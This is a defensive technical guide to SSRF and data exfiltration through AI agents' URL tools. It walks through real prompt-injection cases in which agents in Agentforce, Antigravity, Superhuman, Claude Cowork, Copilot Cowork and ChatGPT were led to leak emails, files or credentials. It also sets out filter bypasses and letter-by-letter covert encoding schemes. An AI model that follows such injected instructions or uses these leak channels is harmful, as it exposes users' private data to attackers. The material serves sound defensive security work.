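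Cloud providers have made such requests harder to trigger by accident. Azure's service answers only requests that carry a special header, which is a line of extra information. Version 2 of the AWS service, IMDSv2, requires the client to obtain a secret token with a PUT request and include it in every later request. A tool that only downloads pages with GET requests can't obtain the token. Version 1 needs no token, and AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* shows that operators can still allow both versions on one machine. Machines built from the standard Amazon Linux 2023 image accept only version 2 by default, according to AWS's *IMDSv2*.

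Operators should turn off version 1 of the metadata service everywhere, but this doesn't protect the company's other internal systems. It also doesn't protect the metadata service if the tool lets a caller choose the request's method and headers. Arghire (2026), in *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, reported that hackers were using an SSRF flaw in MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning models, to steal credentials.

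### The validation procedure

A correct validator performs these steps for each request:

1. Parse the URL once into its scheme (such as `https`), host, port and path. Refuse it if it contains a username, a backslash, a space or a control character.
2. Refuse any scheme except HTTPS and any port except 443, unless the task needs another.
3. Convert the host to lower case, remove a final dot, and require an exact match with an entry on the allowlist.
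4. Look up the host in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into IP addresses, and collect every IPv4 and IPv6 address it returns.
5. Refuse the request if any of these addresses is internal or reserved.
6. Connect to one of the checked addresses without a second lookup. Keep the original host name for the security certificate check and the request's Host header.
7. Do not follow redirects automatically. If the server returns one, treat the new address as a new URL and start again at step 1, with a limit of perhaps five redirects.

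The function that validates a URL should also fetch the page. If it only returns yes or no, other code has to make the connection, and many documented flaws arise because that code connects to a different destination from the one the validator approved.

### Matching the scheme and host

Some tools accept the `file` scheme, which reads from the server's own disk. The Hacker News' *Chainlit AI Framework Flaws Enable Data Theft via File Read and SSRF* (2026) reports that the security firm BlueRock found this fault in Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, which converts documents to Markdown and would open any web address or file a caller named. If the server ran on an AWS machine with version 1 of the metadata service, a caller could obtain the machine's credentials. Restricting the scheme blocks file access, and restricting the port keeps the tool from reaching databases and other services on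 a permitted host.

Exact matching of host names prevents a common error. If the allowlist contains `supplier.example`, checking only how the host ends would also accept `notsupplier.example`, which anyone could register. Checking only how it starts would accept `supplier.example.attacker.example`. To permit subdomains, the validator can require a dot before the listed name. Listing each subdomain separately is safer, because some companies let outsiders publish on their subdomains.

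Parsing a URL only once matters because libraries can parse unusual URLs differently. If one library checks the URL and another sends the request, the first may extract a harmless host and the second an internal one. Open WebUI, a self-hosted AI platform that fetches web pages for its users, had this flaw. According to GCVE's *GHSA-8W7Q-Q5JP-JVGX* (2026), it checked the host that Python's `urlparse` extracted and then passed the URL to the `requests` library, which could parse it differently. OSV's *CVE-2026-45400* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 8.5 out of 10 and lists version 0.9.5 as the fix.

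Most HTTP libraries accept only a complete URL and parse it again, so the validator should build a clean URL from the parts it has checked and never pass on the original string.

### Recognising internal addresses

An IP address can be written in several forms. An IPv4 address is a 32-bit number, so 169.254.169.254 can also be written as 2852039166 (169 × 256³ + 254 × 256² + 169 × 256 + 254). Many programs accept this decimal form, but a text filter that looks only for the dotted form will miss it. A validator should convert each address to a number and check whether it lies in a reserved range.

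The table uses the standard notation for address ranges, where the number after the slash is the number of fixed leading bits. For example, 10.0.0.0/8 covers every IPv4 address that starts with 10.

| Addresses | Use |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16 | Private IPv4 networks |
| fc00::/7 | Private IPv6 networks |
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | Loopback, a machine's connection to itself |
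| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | Link-local, for the immediate network only |
| 0.0.0.0/8, 100.64.0.0/10, 192.0.0.0/24 | Other reserved IPv4 ranges |
| ::ffff:0:0/96, 64:ff9b::/96 | IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address |
| 168.63.129.16 | An internal Azure service |

The AWS metadata service also has an IPv6 address, fd00:ec2::254. This address is in the private range, so a filter that blocks only link-local addresses will miss it.

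Open WebUI's filter had several faults of this kind. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45331* (2026), versions before 0.9.0 let every IPv6 address through. The code used a library to check whether an address was private, but with an option that the library did not support for IPv6. The library returned an error, and the filter treated the error as meaning that the address was not private. A validator should refuse the request whenever one of its checks returns an error. The same versions accepted internal IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 form, such as ::ffff:10.0.0.1.

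A later version used Python's standard library to check whether an address was "global", meaning reachable across the public internet. This failed on networks with a NAT64 gateway, which lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4 ones by placing the IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70485* explains that the prefix for such addresses is global, so the filter accepted them even when they contained the metadata address. Version 0.11.0 fixed this, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-70485 Detail*. A validator can extract and check the inner IPv4 address, or refuse the whole range.

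The Azure address in the table is harder to anticipate because it is in ordinary public address space, but Microsoft uses it for an internal platform service. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-87999* therefore concludes that a "global" address is not necessarily external. Open WebUI 0.11.1 replaced the library's test with an explicit list of blocked ranges, which operators can extend but not shorten.

### Redirects and changing DNS answers

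A web server can answer a request with a redirect, which is a status code such as 301 or 302 and a new address. Many HTTP libraries follow it automatically. An attacker can therefore submit the address of a harmless-looking public server, which passes the check, and have that server redirect the request to an internal machine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2755* (2026) lists three HTTP clients in Open WebUI that followed redirects without checking the new address, even after an earlier security fix.

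OWASP advises developers to turn redirects off. With redirects off, a purchasing assistant would fail on the many shops that redirect visitors from `supplier.example` to `www.supplier.example`, so checking the address each redirect leads to is more practical. The validator should also drop any login token when a redirect leads to a different host, or the new host will receive it.

DNS rebinding exploits the time between the check and the connection. The attacker controls the DNS server for a host name and sets its answers not to be cached. The server returns a public address when the validator looks up the name, then an internal one when the HTTP library looks it up again.

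Open WebUI was vulnerable to this attack until version 0.11.0. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3647* (2026) calls the old check "an opinion about a past lookup". Any user with an account could try the attack, and most of the affected features returned the internal system's response. One feature downloaded an image from an address and had a vision model describe it, so the attacker could read an internal page through the model's description. Success depended partly on timing, but the attack could be repeated. The fixed code resolves the name once and connects to the address it checked.

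The first version of this fix covered only one of the five features that fetched URLs. Researchers then reported the other four one by one. If all five had used one shared fetch function, a single fix would have covered them.

Requiring HTTPS adds protection against rebinding. An internal machine normally has no valid certificate for the attacker's host name, so the connection fails before the tool sends its request.

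### Pages opened in a browser

Some agents open pages in a real browser because many sites need one to display their content. This makes validation harder, since a page can make dozens of its own requests for images, scripts and data. Open WebUI has an optional loader that uses Playwright, a program that controls a browser. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2743* (2026) reports that until version 0.9.6, the loader checked only the first URL and let the browser follow any redirects.

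The code that replaced it intercepted the browser's requests but validated only those for the page itself. A script on the page could still request data from an internal service and write it into the page, which the loader then returned to the user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3653* (2026) dates this fault to version 0.9.6, the release that fixed the redirects. Version 0.11.0 validates every intercepted request and every redirect. It also blocks WebSockets (long-lived two-way connections) and service workers (scripts that run in the background), because their requests had bypassed the interceptor.

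One gap remained because the validator looked up the host name in Python and the browser then looked it up again. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87996* (2026) reports that this allowed DNS rebinding until version 0.11.1. An operator who needs a browser should therefore run it in a separate container with no route to internal systems. OSV notes that such a deployment would have lost nothing to the unchecked scripts.

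### Copilot Studio and ChatGPT

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets customers build assistants, including ones that send a web request when a user types a certain phrase. *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* describes how researchers at the security company Tenable used this feature to reach Microsoft's own infrastructure. Copilot Studio blocked the metadata service's address when they entered it directly, in decimal form or through a host name that pointed to it. But it accepted the address of a server they controlled, then followed that server's redirect to the metadata service.

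The researchers also had to get past the metadata service's own protection. Azure requires the header `Metadata: true` and rejects requests with an `X-Forwarded-For` header, which shows that something has relayed the request. Copilot Studio let the researchers add the first header but inserted the second automatically. But it also accepted line breaks in a header's value, which they used to push `X-Forwarded-For` into the request body, where the metadata service ignored it.

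The metadata service then returned an access token, which the researchers used to find an internal Cosmos DB database and obtain its master keys. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's addresses, but Copilot Studio had one, so the researchers could read and write to the database through Copilot Studio. They also reached other machines on the same local network. They saw no other customer's data directly, though customers shared the infrastructure. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2024-38206, rated it critical and quickly began to address it. Checking every redirect would have stopped the attack, and rejecting line breaks in headers would have preserved Azure's second defence.

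ChatGPT had a similar flaw in 2025. The creator of a custom GPT, a tailored version of ChatGPT, can define "actions" that call outside services. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, used an action to obtain an access token from Azure's metadata service. According to BeyondMachines' *SSRF vulnerability in ChatGPT Custom GPTs Actions exposes Azure cloud infrastructure*, ChatGPT required an HTTPS address but followed a redirect from Krut's server to the metadata service's plain HTTP address. The action's API key settings let him supply the header that the metadata service requires. The token could have given him access to the cloud infrastructure behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and quickly patched it.

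Applying the HTTPS rule again after the redirect would have stopped the request in ChatGPT. GCVE's *CVE-2025-69222* (2026) records that one version of LibreChat, an open-source alternative with a similar feature, by default did not restrict which services an action could contact.

In both the Microsoft and OpenAI cases, the attacker was a customer who configured the request. The purchasing assistant's user is honest, so an attacker would have to work through injected text and could set only what the model can set. If the fetch tool accepts only a URL, the attacker cannot add a header.

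### MCP servers

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports SSRF flaws in the MCP servers of five organisations. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who wrote the working draft on MCP security, found the flaws at all five. Two of the cases show how a partial check can fail.

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases let the agent supply part of a request's path. Its HTTP client had no redirect policy and did not check the target's IP address. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* explains that a malicious prompt could supply a path that triggers an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. Fixing the host in advance is therefore not enough if the permitted site has such a page. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges.

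JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that didn't need the check because it never fetched a caller's URL. The bank confirmed the flaw and deployed a fix.

Developers also make mistakes in the validator. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a critical SSRF flaw in the two functions that an open-source MCP fetch server used to validate URLs and IP addresses. The flaw affects version 1.1.0, and version 1.2.0 fixes it.

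Estimates of how common SSRF is in MCP servers vary widely. CloudSEK cites an analysis by BlueRock that found 36.7% of more than 7,000 servers vulnerable, and *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of MCP threats, cites an industry figure of up to 30%. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* estimates that only 3.1% to 8.6% of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories contain an exploitable flaw of any kind.

The samples differ, but the definitions probably matter more. A server that fetches any URL has the weakness, but an attacker can exploit it only if the server can reach something valuable. Automated searches also overcount. Trend Micro used AI to look for flaws and judged only 4.1% of the reported ones to be exploitable. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested running servers instead of reading code and found 68 reportable flaws of all kinds in 414 servers, including SSRF flaws that targeted metadata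 services. The true share of exploitable servers is probably well below a third, but an operator can test its own server more easily than it can estimate that share.

Syed's draft describes three test requests: one to a harmless outside server, one that redirects to an internal address, and one directly to the metadata service. The first should succeed and the other two should fail. A fuller test would add alternative forms of an internal address and a host name whose DNS answer changes between lookups.

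### Allowlists and blocked ranges

A list of blocked ranges lets through any address the operator did not anticipate. OWASP warns against relying on a blocklist because attackers have ready-made tools for getting around one, and it recommends an allowlist, which refuses every address the operator has not approved. The history of Open WebUI supports this advice, since an exact host allowlist would have refused the decimal, NAT64 and Azure addresses without checking IP ranges.

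An allowlist also makes DNS rebinding much harder, because the attacker can't use their own domain and would need to control an approved supplier's DNS records. The IP check is still worth keeping for that case, and for approved names that point to an internal address by mistake.

The disadvantage is that the purchasing assistant can't visit a supplier that nobody has approved, which is a problem when its task is to find new ones. Many agents have to read the open web, so their developers rely on blocked ranges instead. The documentation for Definable, an agent framework, describes this kind of SSRF protection. It names private, loopback, link-local and metadata addresses, but ::1 is the only IPv6 address it mentions. A developer who uses such a feature should test the other ranges in the table.

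The assistant could use two tools instead. The first would contact approved suppliers and might have access to the company's accounts with them. The second would read any public page, but with blocked IP ranges, no login details and no route to internal machines. When the assistant finds a promising new supplier, an employee could add its host to the allowlist. Open browsing lets an attacker's server receive data in a request's URL, so the second tool should not run in a session that holds secrets.

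If a task needs an internal service, the operator should approve that exact combination of host, address and port. Turning off the check for a whole private range would expose everything else in it.

### Application checks and network proxies

The validator can run inside the application or in a proxy, a separate server that the agent's outgoing requests must pass through. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* describes Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from Stripe. Smokescreen looks up each host name itself and checks the IP address when it connects, so the agent's software cannot look up the name again. Each service can have its own allowlist.

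A proxy covers every program that uses it, including a browser. It also handles redirects to a new host without special code, because the new host requires a new connection. The proxy must perform the IP check itself. If an application looks up a name, approves the address and then passes the name to the proxy, the application recreates the gap that DNS rebinding exploits.

With HTTPS, the proxy can normally read the host and port but not the path, so rules about particular pages belong in the application. The application can also check which tool made the request and for which task, and return a useful error message to the model.

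A program can also ignore its proxy settings, so the operator needs a firewall rule that blocks direct connections. Microsoft tells developers to make their software bypass any proxy when it contacts the metadata service, and the traffic never leaves the host, so a proxy or firewall elsewhere on the network can't block it. The operator has to block the service's address on the machine or in the container that runs the fetch tool. AWS lets operators limit how many network hops the response carrying the session token may travel. A limit of one can keep the token from reaching a container, but it can also break legitimate software there.

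These measures work best together, since each can make up for mistakes in the others. Syed's draft calls for limits on outgoing connections at the operating system or container level, independent of the application's checks. Operators should also give the fetch server's cloud role as few permissions as possible, so that stolen credentials give an attacker little access.

### What a correct validator leaves open

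A URL validator controls where a request goes but not what comes back, so the result still needs screening. If an approved supplier's site carries an injected instruction, perhaps in a customer review, the validator will let the agent fetch that page like any other.

URL validation also protects only the code that uses it. Padilla counted 687 tools on public MCP servers that let callers run shell commands on the server without access controls. Through such a tool, an agent can start an ordinary download program that never calls the validator. Only controls outside the application, such as a firewall rule or a container with no internal route, can stop that request.

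An agent's software can also make requests outside tool calls. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) describes a toolkit that accepted chat attachments as URLs and downloaded them on the server without validation. *MCP-38* describes another route, in which an agent's software connects to a malicious MCP server and fetches the login addresses the server supplies. Developers should therefore search their code for every place that opens a network connection, not only for the fetch tool.

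Finally, an approved site can still receive data it should not have. The validator would let the purchasing assistant send a stolen API key to any approved site, including one where the attacker can read it.

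## Why can data still leak through an approved address?

URL controls are meant to keep an agent's requests out of internal systems and to keep private data from reaching outsiders. Knowing which machine a request will reach is enough to protect internal systems, but to prevent exfiltration the operator must also know who can read the record of the request at the other end, which the address alone rarely shows.

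OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs they receive, and that a program may request a URL in the background when it loads an image or previews a link. The user may then read a harmless answer after the data has already left. Even a URL that contains no secret reveals a little information, because it shows which page the agent chose.

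Between September 2025 and July 2026, researchers published ways to get data out of six products that each had a rule meant to prevent this.

### Salesforce's expired domain

Agentforce is Salesforce's software for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many of these companies have a web form where strangers can leave their contact details, which Salesforce stores as a sales lead. *ForcedLeak* (2025) describes how the security firm Noma planted an injection in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the lead, the agent followed the hidden instructions. It collected the email addresses of the company's leads and ended its answer with an image whose URL contained them.

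To display the image, the employee's browser had to request that URL. Salesforce restricted such requests with a Content Security Policy (CSP), which a website sends to tell the browser which hosts a page may load images and other content from. The policy still allowed `my-salesforce-cms.com`, although the domain's registration had lapsed. Noma bought the domain for $5 and received the email addresses in its server log.

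Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and made it public on 25 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to URLs outside an allowlist. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates this restriction to 8 September.

Recovering the expired domain would not have been enough, because the image policy that Noma published also allowed every host under `amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage there and log the requests it receives, so an attacker may not have needed the expired domain. Operators should avoid such wildcards and regularly check who owns each listed host.

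### Services that record requests for anyone

Google's coding tool Antigravity gives its agent a browser with an allowlist of sites. In the November 2025 demonstration, the browser sent the stolen cloud credentials to `webhook.site`. Developers use this service to test software because anyone can create an address there and read every request it receives. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the site was on Google's default allowlist, so the attacker did not need to bypass it.

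Google relied on a warning that users see when they first open Antigravity. Willison noted that Google also listed data exfiltration among the known issues it was working to fix. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Security Guide*, updated in March 2026, still described `webhook.site` as a default entry. In June, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) reported another leak, in which Antigravity's chat window loaded an image.

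Attackers can also receive stolen data through well-known hosts. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a policy that let it load images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. A URL can contain the answers to a Google form, and requesting that URL submits them. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes an injected email that told the assistant to give users a feedback form. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant copied other messages into the form's URL and presented it as an image. The browser tried to load the image, which submitted the messages to the attacker. In one test, a single reply from the assistant leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The user never had to open the malicious email.

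PromptArmor reported this on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released further patches up to 11 January 2026.

The same method later worked on OpenAI's Codex, which had recently expanded from coding to everyday office tasks. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a malicious email made Codex submit other emails to a Google form through an image. PromptArmor reported the flaw in April 2026, and OpenAI has fixed it.

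Agentforce Coworker hides all URLs until an administrator lists the hosts to trust. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* gives `docs.google.com` as an example. An administrator who copies it could repeat the mistake, because the URL of a form on that host could then pass the check, although it would leak data only if a program or person requested it. An operator who needs a few documents from such a host should list their full addresses, if the software allows it.

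### The vendor's own API

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only a short list of hosts. One of them is `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to reach Anthropic's services. An attacker can open an account there like any other customer.

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, used a document containing a hidden instruction to demonstrate this problem. The instruction included the attacker's API key and told the agent to upload one of the user's files with it. The agent did so without asking for approval. Anthropic had meant to allow requests to the host that received the file, but because the request used the attacker's key, the file went to the attacker's account, where the attacker could read it.

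Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had reported the same flaw in Claude's chat product in October 2025. His Embrace The Red blog post *Claude Pirate* says an attacker could take up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, then said five days later that this was an error. After PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

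Rehberger suggests letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. A host allowlist can't enforce this because HTTPS encrypts the API key. A gateway that decrypts the traffic could enforce it by discarding any key the agent supplies and adding the user's own.

Even a perfect host list for the virtual machine would leave other routes open. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the network restrictions entirely. An operator who shortens the list still needs a separate rule for those tools.

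### Images and link previews

In the Agentforce and Superhuman attacks, the agent only wrote text, and the user's browser made the request that leaked the data. A validator inside the agent's fetch tool does not check requests made by browsers, by email programs that load images, or by messaging apps that preview links.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork relied on approval rather than address restrictions. According to Microsoft's documentation, which PromptArmor quotes, the agent asks permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) found that it did not ask when the recipient was the user. A message to the user could still leak data because it could contain an image from an outside server, and opening the message sent a request to that server.

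Copilot Cowork could also obtain download links that work without a login. An injection could make it put such a link in the image's URL, giving the attacker access to a whole file through one short address. The attack worked in all five trials, according to daily.dev's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a summary of PromptArmor's findings. Administrators can limit the damage by restricting downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but this also interferes with legitimate use. A narrower remedy would be to remove external images from every message the agent writes, including those to its own user.

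Link previews can leak data in a similar way. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app requests the page to get its title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes an injection that makes an agent include a link containing private data in its reply. The preview request leaks the data as soon as the reply arrives, whereas without previews the user would have to click the link. OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can use through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram configuration, though its `linkPreview` setting can turn previews off. Developers who post an agent's messages to Slack can disable previews by setting `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false (Willison, 2024).

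An attacker can also put instructions in the title or description of a linked page, which some agents automatically add to their context as a preview. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this in 480 runs with an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The agent leaked private data from its context with a probability of about 0.89, even when its final answer looked harmless. Larger models would probably follow such instructions less often, but developers should still screen preview text like any other tool result.

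A CSP can stop a browser from loading images from unknown hosts, but many websites route images through their own approved server, which downloads the original and passes it on. The browser contacts only the approved server, but the attacker still receives the request. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* lists such servers as one way data can leak. After finding an image leak in the note-taking program Notion, PromptArmor advised the company to prevent its image server from forwarding requests to unapproved hosts.

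It is therefore safer to check the agent's output before anything displays it. The layer can remove images and links that break its URL rule, or show their addresses as plain text that no program will load.

### Fetching only URLs that someone supplied

An alternative to approving hosts is to stop the model from writing its own URLs. Most attacks of this kind require the model to build a new URL by joining the attacker's host to the stolen data. A fetch tool that accepts only complete URLs that already exist outside the model's output will refuse the new one, even if the model has been tricked into requesting it.

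Anthropic introduced such a rule for Claude's `web_fetch` tool in September 2025. The tool could fetch a URL only if the same URL had already appeared in the conversation, in one of these places:

- a message from the user
- a result from a tool that the developer's own software runs
- the results of an earlier search or fetch

Ordinary code enforced this by comparing the requested URL with the earlier ones, so a prompt injection could not override the check. Developers could also restrict the tool to chosen domains.

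Willison considered the ban on invented URLs the most useful part, but he saw a weakness in the list of sources. Many applications insert emails or documents into the user's message, so an attacker's URL in one of them counts as supplied by the user. Developers can avoid this by recording where each piece of text came from before combining the text.

Attackers could also supply their own URLs on a fetched page. In July 2026, Ayush Paul demonstrated this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The page told Claude to find its user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name. Each page led to further links, so Claude fetched only URLs that had appeared on an earlier page, as the rule required. Paul read the user's name, home city and employer from the order of the requests. His site showed the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves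 as Claude, so a person who checked the page would not have seen them.

Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the tool by preventing it from following links on pages it had fetched. This makes the tool somewhat less useful, because the purchasing assistant could no longer open a supplier's home page and follow a link to its price list. It would have to find the price list through a search, or the employee would have to provide the address.

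Other products apply similar rules to the agent's answers. Glean's *Untrusted URL monitoring* describes a policy for a workplace AI assistant that keeps a link if the user provided it, a trusted tool returned it, or its domain is trusted. The policy can remove links the model invented and real links from an untrusted source. The trusted-domain exception has the same weakness as any host list, since a trusted domain may include a form or a request log.

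### OpenAI's rule for exact URLs

OpenAI has been trying to close this channel in ChatGPT for several years. Rehberger reported leaks through images in early 2023, and OpenAI added a check called `url_safe` that December. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes a bypass that Rehberger reported in October 2024. OpenAI published a more precise rule in January 2026, along with the technical paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

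OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Such sites often redirect to other hosts, and a short list would produce frequent warnings, because people visit far more than a handful of well-known sites. OpenAI's rule therefore approves individual URLs:

1. A crawler records URLs that it finds on the public web. It has no access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data.
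2. When the agent is about to load a URL automatically, software looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning before opening the link.

A URL that existed on the public web independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. Adding a secret to a public URL produces a different URL, which is almost certainly not in the index. The rule also lets the agent visit most of the web, including sites nobody at the company has heard of.

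URLs in the user's own messages are an exception. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, his review of the paper on Embrace The Red, Rehberger writes that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT treats these URLs as safe for the rest of the chat. This is convenient for private pages that no crawler can find, but a user who pastes in a suspicious email may approve the attacker's link in it.

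Applied to the six cases, the rule would have stopped most of the leaks, but only if it also covered requests from browsers and email programs:

| Product | How the data left | Would an exact-URL rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce | Email addresses in an image URL | Yes, if it covers images in the answer |
| Google Antigravity | Credentials in a page URL | Yes |
| Superhuman | Email text in a form URL, loaded as an image | Yes, if it covers images in the answer |
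| Claude Cowork | A file in the body of an upload request | No, because the URL itself contains no secret |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork | A download link in an image URL | Yes, if it covers images in messages |
| Claude's `web_fetch` | The order in which the agent opened links | Only if the pages are missing from the index |

An agent that can upload files or submit forms therefore also needs a rule for what it sends in the body of a request. The simplest rule is to limit the fetch tool to GET requests, which normally have no body, and to give uploads a separate tool with a fixed account.

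Even a single company may not apply a safeguard everywhere it is needed. Rehberger warned that some developers at OpenAI might not use the safeguard because they don't know about it. PromptArmor found the leak in Codex less than three months after OpenAI announced the rule. A consistently applied check would have refused the Google Forms URL in that attack, because the URL contained the text of private emails and so can't have been in a public index.

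### How much a choice of URL reveals

An exact-URL rule stops the agent from writing data into an address, but the agent can still leak data through its choice of permitted address. If an attacker can see which of k URLs the agent requests, each request conveys at most log₂(k) bits. With two URLs, a request can convey one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. With 36 URLs, one for each letter and digit, it can convey one character, or up to about 5.17 bits.

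A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂(N) bits, so the number of requests needed to send it is at least

n = log₂(N) / log₂(k)

rounded up to a whole number. A 16-digit number has 10¹⁶ possible values, or about 53.15 bits. Dividing by 5.17 gives 10.3, so 36 URLs can convey the number in 11 requests. A payment card number takes only 10, because its checksum digit follows from the others.

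The table compares a 16-digit number with a 40-character key in which each character has 64 possible values (240 bits).

| Permitted URLs the attacker can watch | Bits per request | Requests for a 16-digit number | Requests for a 40-character key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 | 240 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 11 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 3 | 13 |

A real attack would usually need more requests than these minimums. To send 16 digits in 11 requests, the agent would have to convert the whole number into a different notation without a mistake. Having the agent open one page for each digit is easier, but takes 16 requests. Each additional request is also another chance for the model or the operator to detect the attack.

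Rehberger described the letter-by-letter method in 2023, and he says in his review that OpenAI's paper also acknowledges it. He notes that a moderately large blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, and that an attacker could use thousands of pages to represent whole words. The ZombieAgent attack used the letter-by-letter method against an earlier safeguard in ChatGPT. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI* reports that the security firm Radware gave the agent a ready-made URL for every letter and digit. OpenAI then restricted which links ChatGPT may open from emails. A link can qualify by appearing in a well-known public index.

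The index makes this attack harder, because the attacker must first get the pages crawled. But it doesn't protect very small secrets. If the purchasing assistant has read in an email that the company urgently needs a part, a dishonest supplier could learn this from a single request, by seeing which of two ordinary product pages the assistant requests. A four-digit PIN can also leak in one request if the attacker has 10,000 indexed pages.

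### Caching, repeat visits and request budgets

Rehberger suggests either storing each response for a few minutes, so that repeat requests for the same URL during that time don't reach the attacker's server, or preventing the agent from visiting a URL twice in one session. Either measure would disrupt a simple code that uses a separate page for each digit. For example, the agent could not send 4111 1111 1111 1111, because it would have to open the page for "1" fifteen times.

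A better code avoids most of this difficulty. If the agent may open each of 36 pages only once, it has 36 options for its first request and 35 for its second. Eleven requests therefore allow 36 × 35 × … × 26 sequences, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁶, which is enough to encode any 16-digit number. The ban on repeat visits still limits the total, since opening all 36 pages in some order conveys about 138 bits, too few for the 40-character key.

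This calculation assumes that the attacker sees the requests in order. Rehberger notes that requests from a browser can arrive out of order, and a defender could also shuffle them. The attacker would then learn only which pages the agent opened, at most 36 bits for 36 pages.

However, the attacker can compensate with more pages. With 160 pages, one for each possible digit in each of the 16 positions, the agent can send a 16-digit number by opening 16 different pages once each, in any order. Caching, banning repeat visits and shuffling requests would not stop this. A ban on repeat visits probably would not have stopped the attack on `web_fetch` either, because each step seems to have led to new URLs.

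A more effective use of caching is to give the agent the crawler's stored copy of a page, so the site's server receives no request. This closes the channel for any page where an older copy is good enough. A purchasing assistant could read product descriptions this way, but it would need live pages to check prices and stock.

Request budgets are easier to reason about, because Q requests, each to one of k pages, convey at most Q × log₂(k) bits. Five requests across 36 pages can convey about 25.8 bits, enough for seven decimal digits. With 1,000 pages, five requests are just enough for a payment card number. The operator controls Q but usually can't know k, so a budget slows a leak but doesn't guarantee that a given secret is safe.

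A request budget must also allow enough requests for the task. An assistant that compares ten suppliers needs to open at least ten pages. The operator could allow many requests to approved suppliers and only two or three to any other site, so that an attacker would need several indexed sites to obtain a long secret. The count should continue across sessions, or an injection that runs every day could send a few digits each time. The layer can also raise an alarm when an agent quickly opens many pages on an unfamiliar site, since a price comparison rarely requires that.

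### What strict rules cost the user

Every rule in this section also blocks some harmless requests. Since Salesforce began to enforce its list, administrators have had to add every outside domain their agents need or risk disrupting their service. In the forum thread *Browser Allow List not available*, one Antigravity user said they had added hundreds of URLs by hand and could find no way to add more than one at a time. Such users are likely to approve entries without much thought or to ask for a wildcard, which brings back the problem that Salesforce had with `amazonaws.com`.

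Frequent warnings have a similar drawback, because people learn to click through them. OpenAI warns users that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning displays the URL, so a user may recognise an email address in it. But a user can't tell what an encoded string contains, and an attack that leaks data letter by letter using indexed pages triggers no warning.

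How much these restrictions limit an agent depends on its task. A company that uses an agent to check orders with five suppliers can list their exact hosts and will rarely need to change them. OpenAI's rule is more practical for an agent that reads news and public documents, because most of those pages are already in a search index. It works less well for pages that a site creates on request. If the purchasing assistant searches a supplier's catalogue for 250 units of a part, the resulting URL may be one that nobody has requested before.

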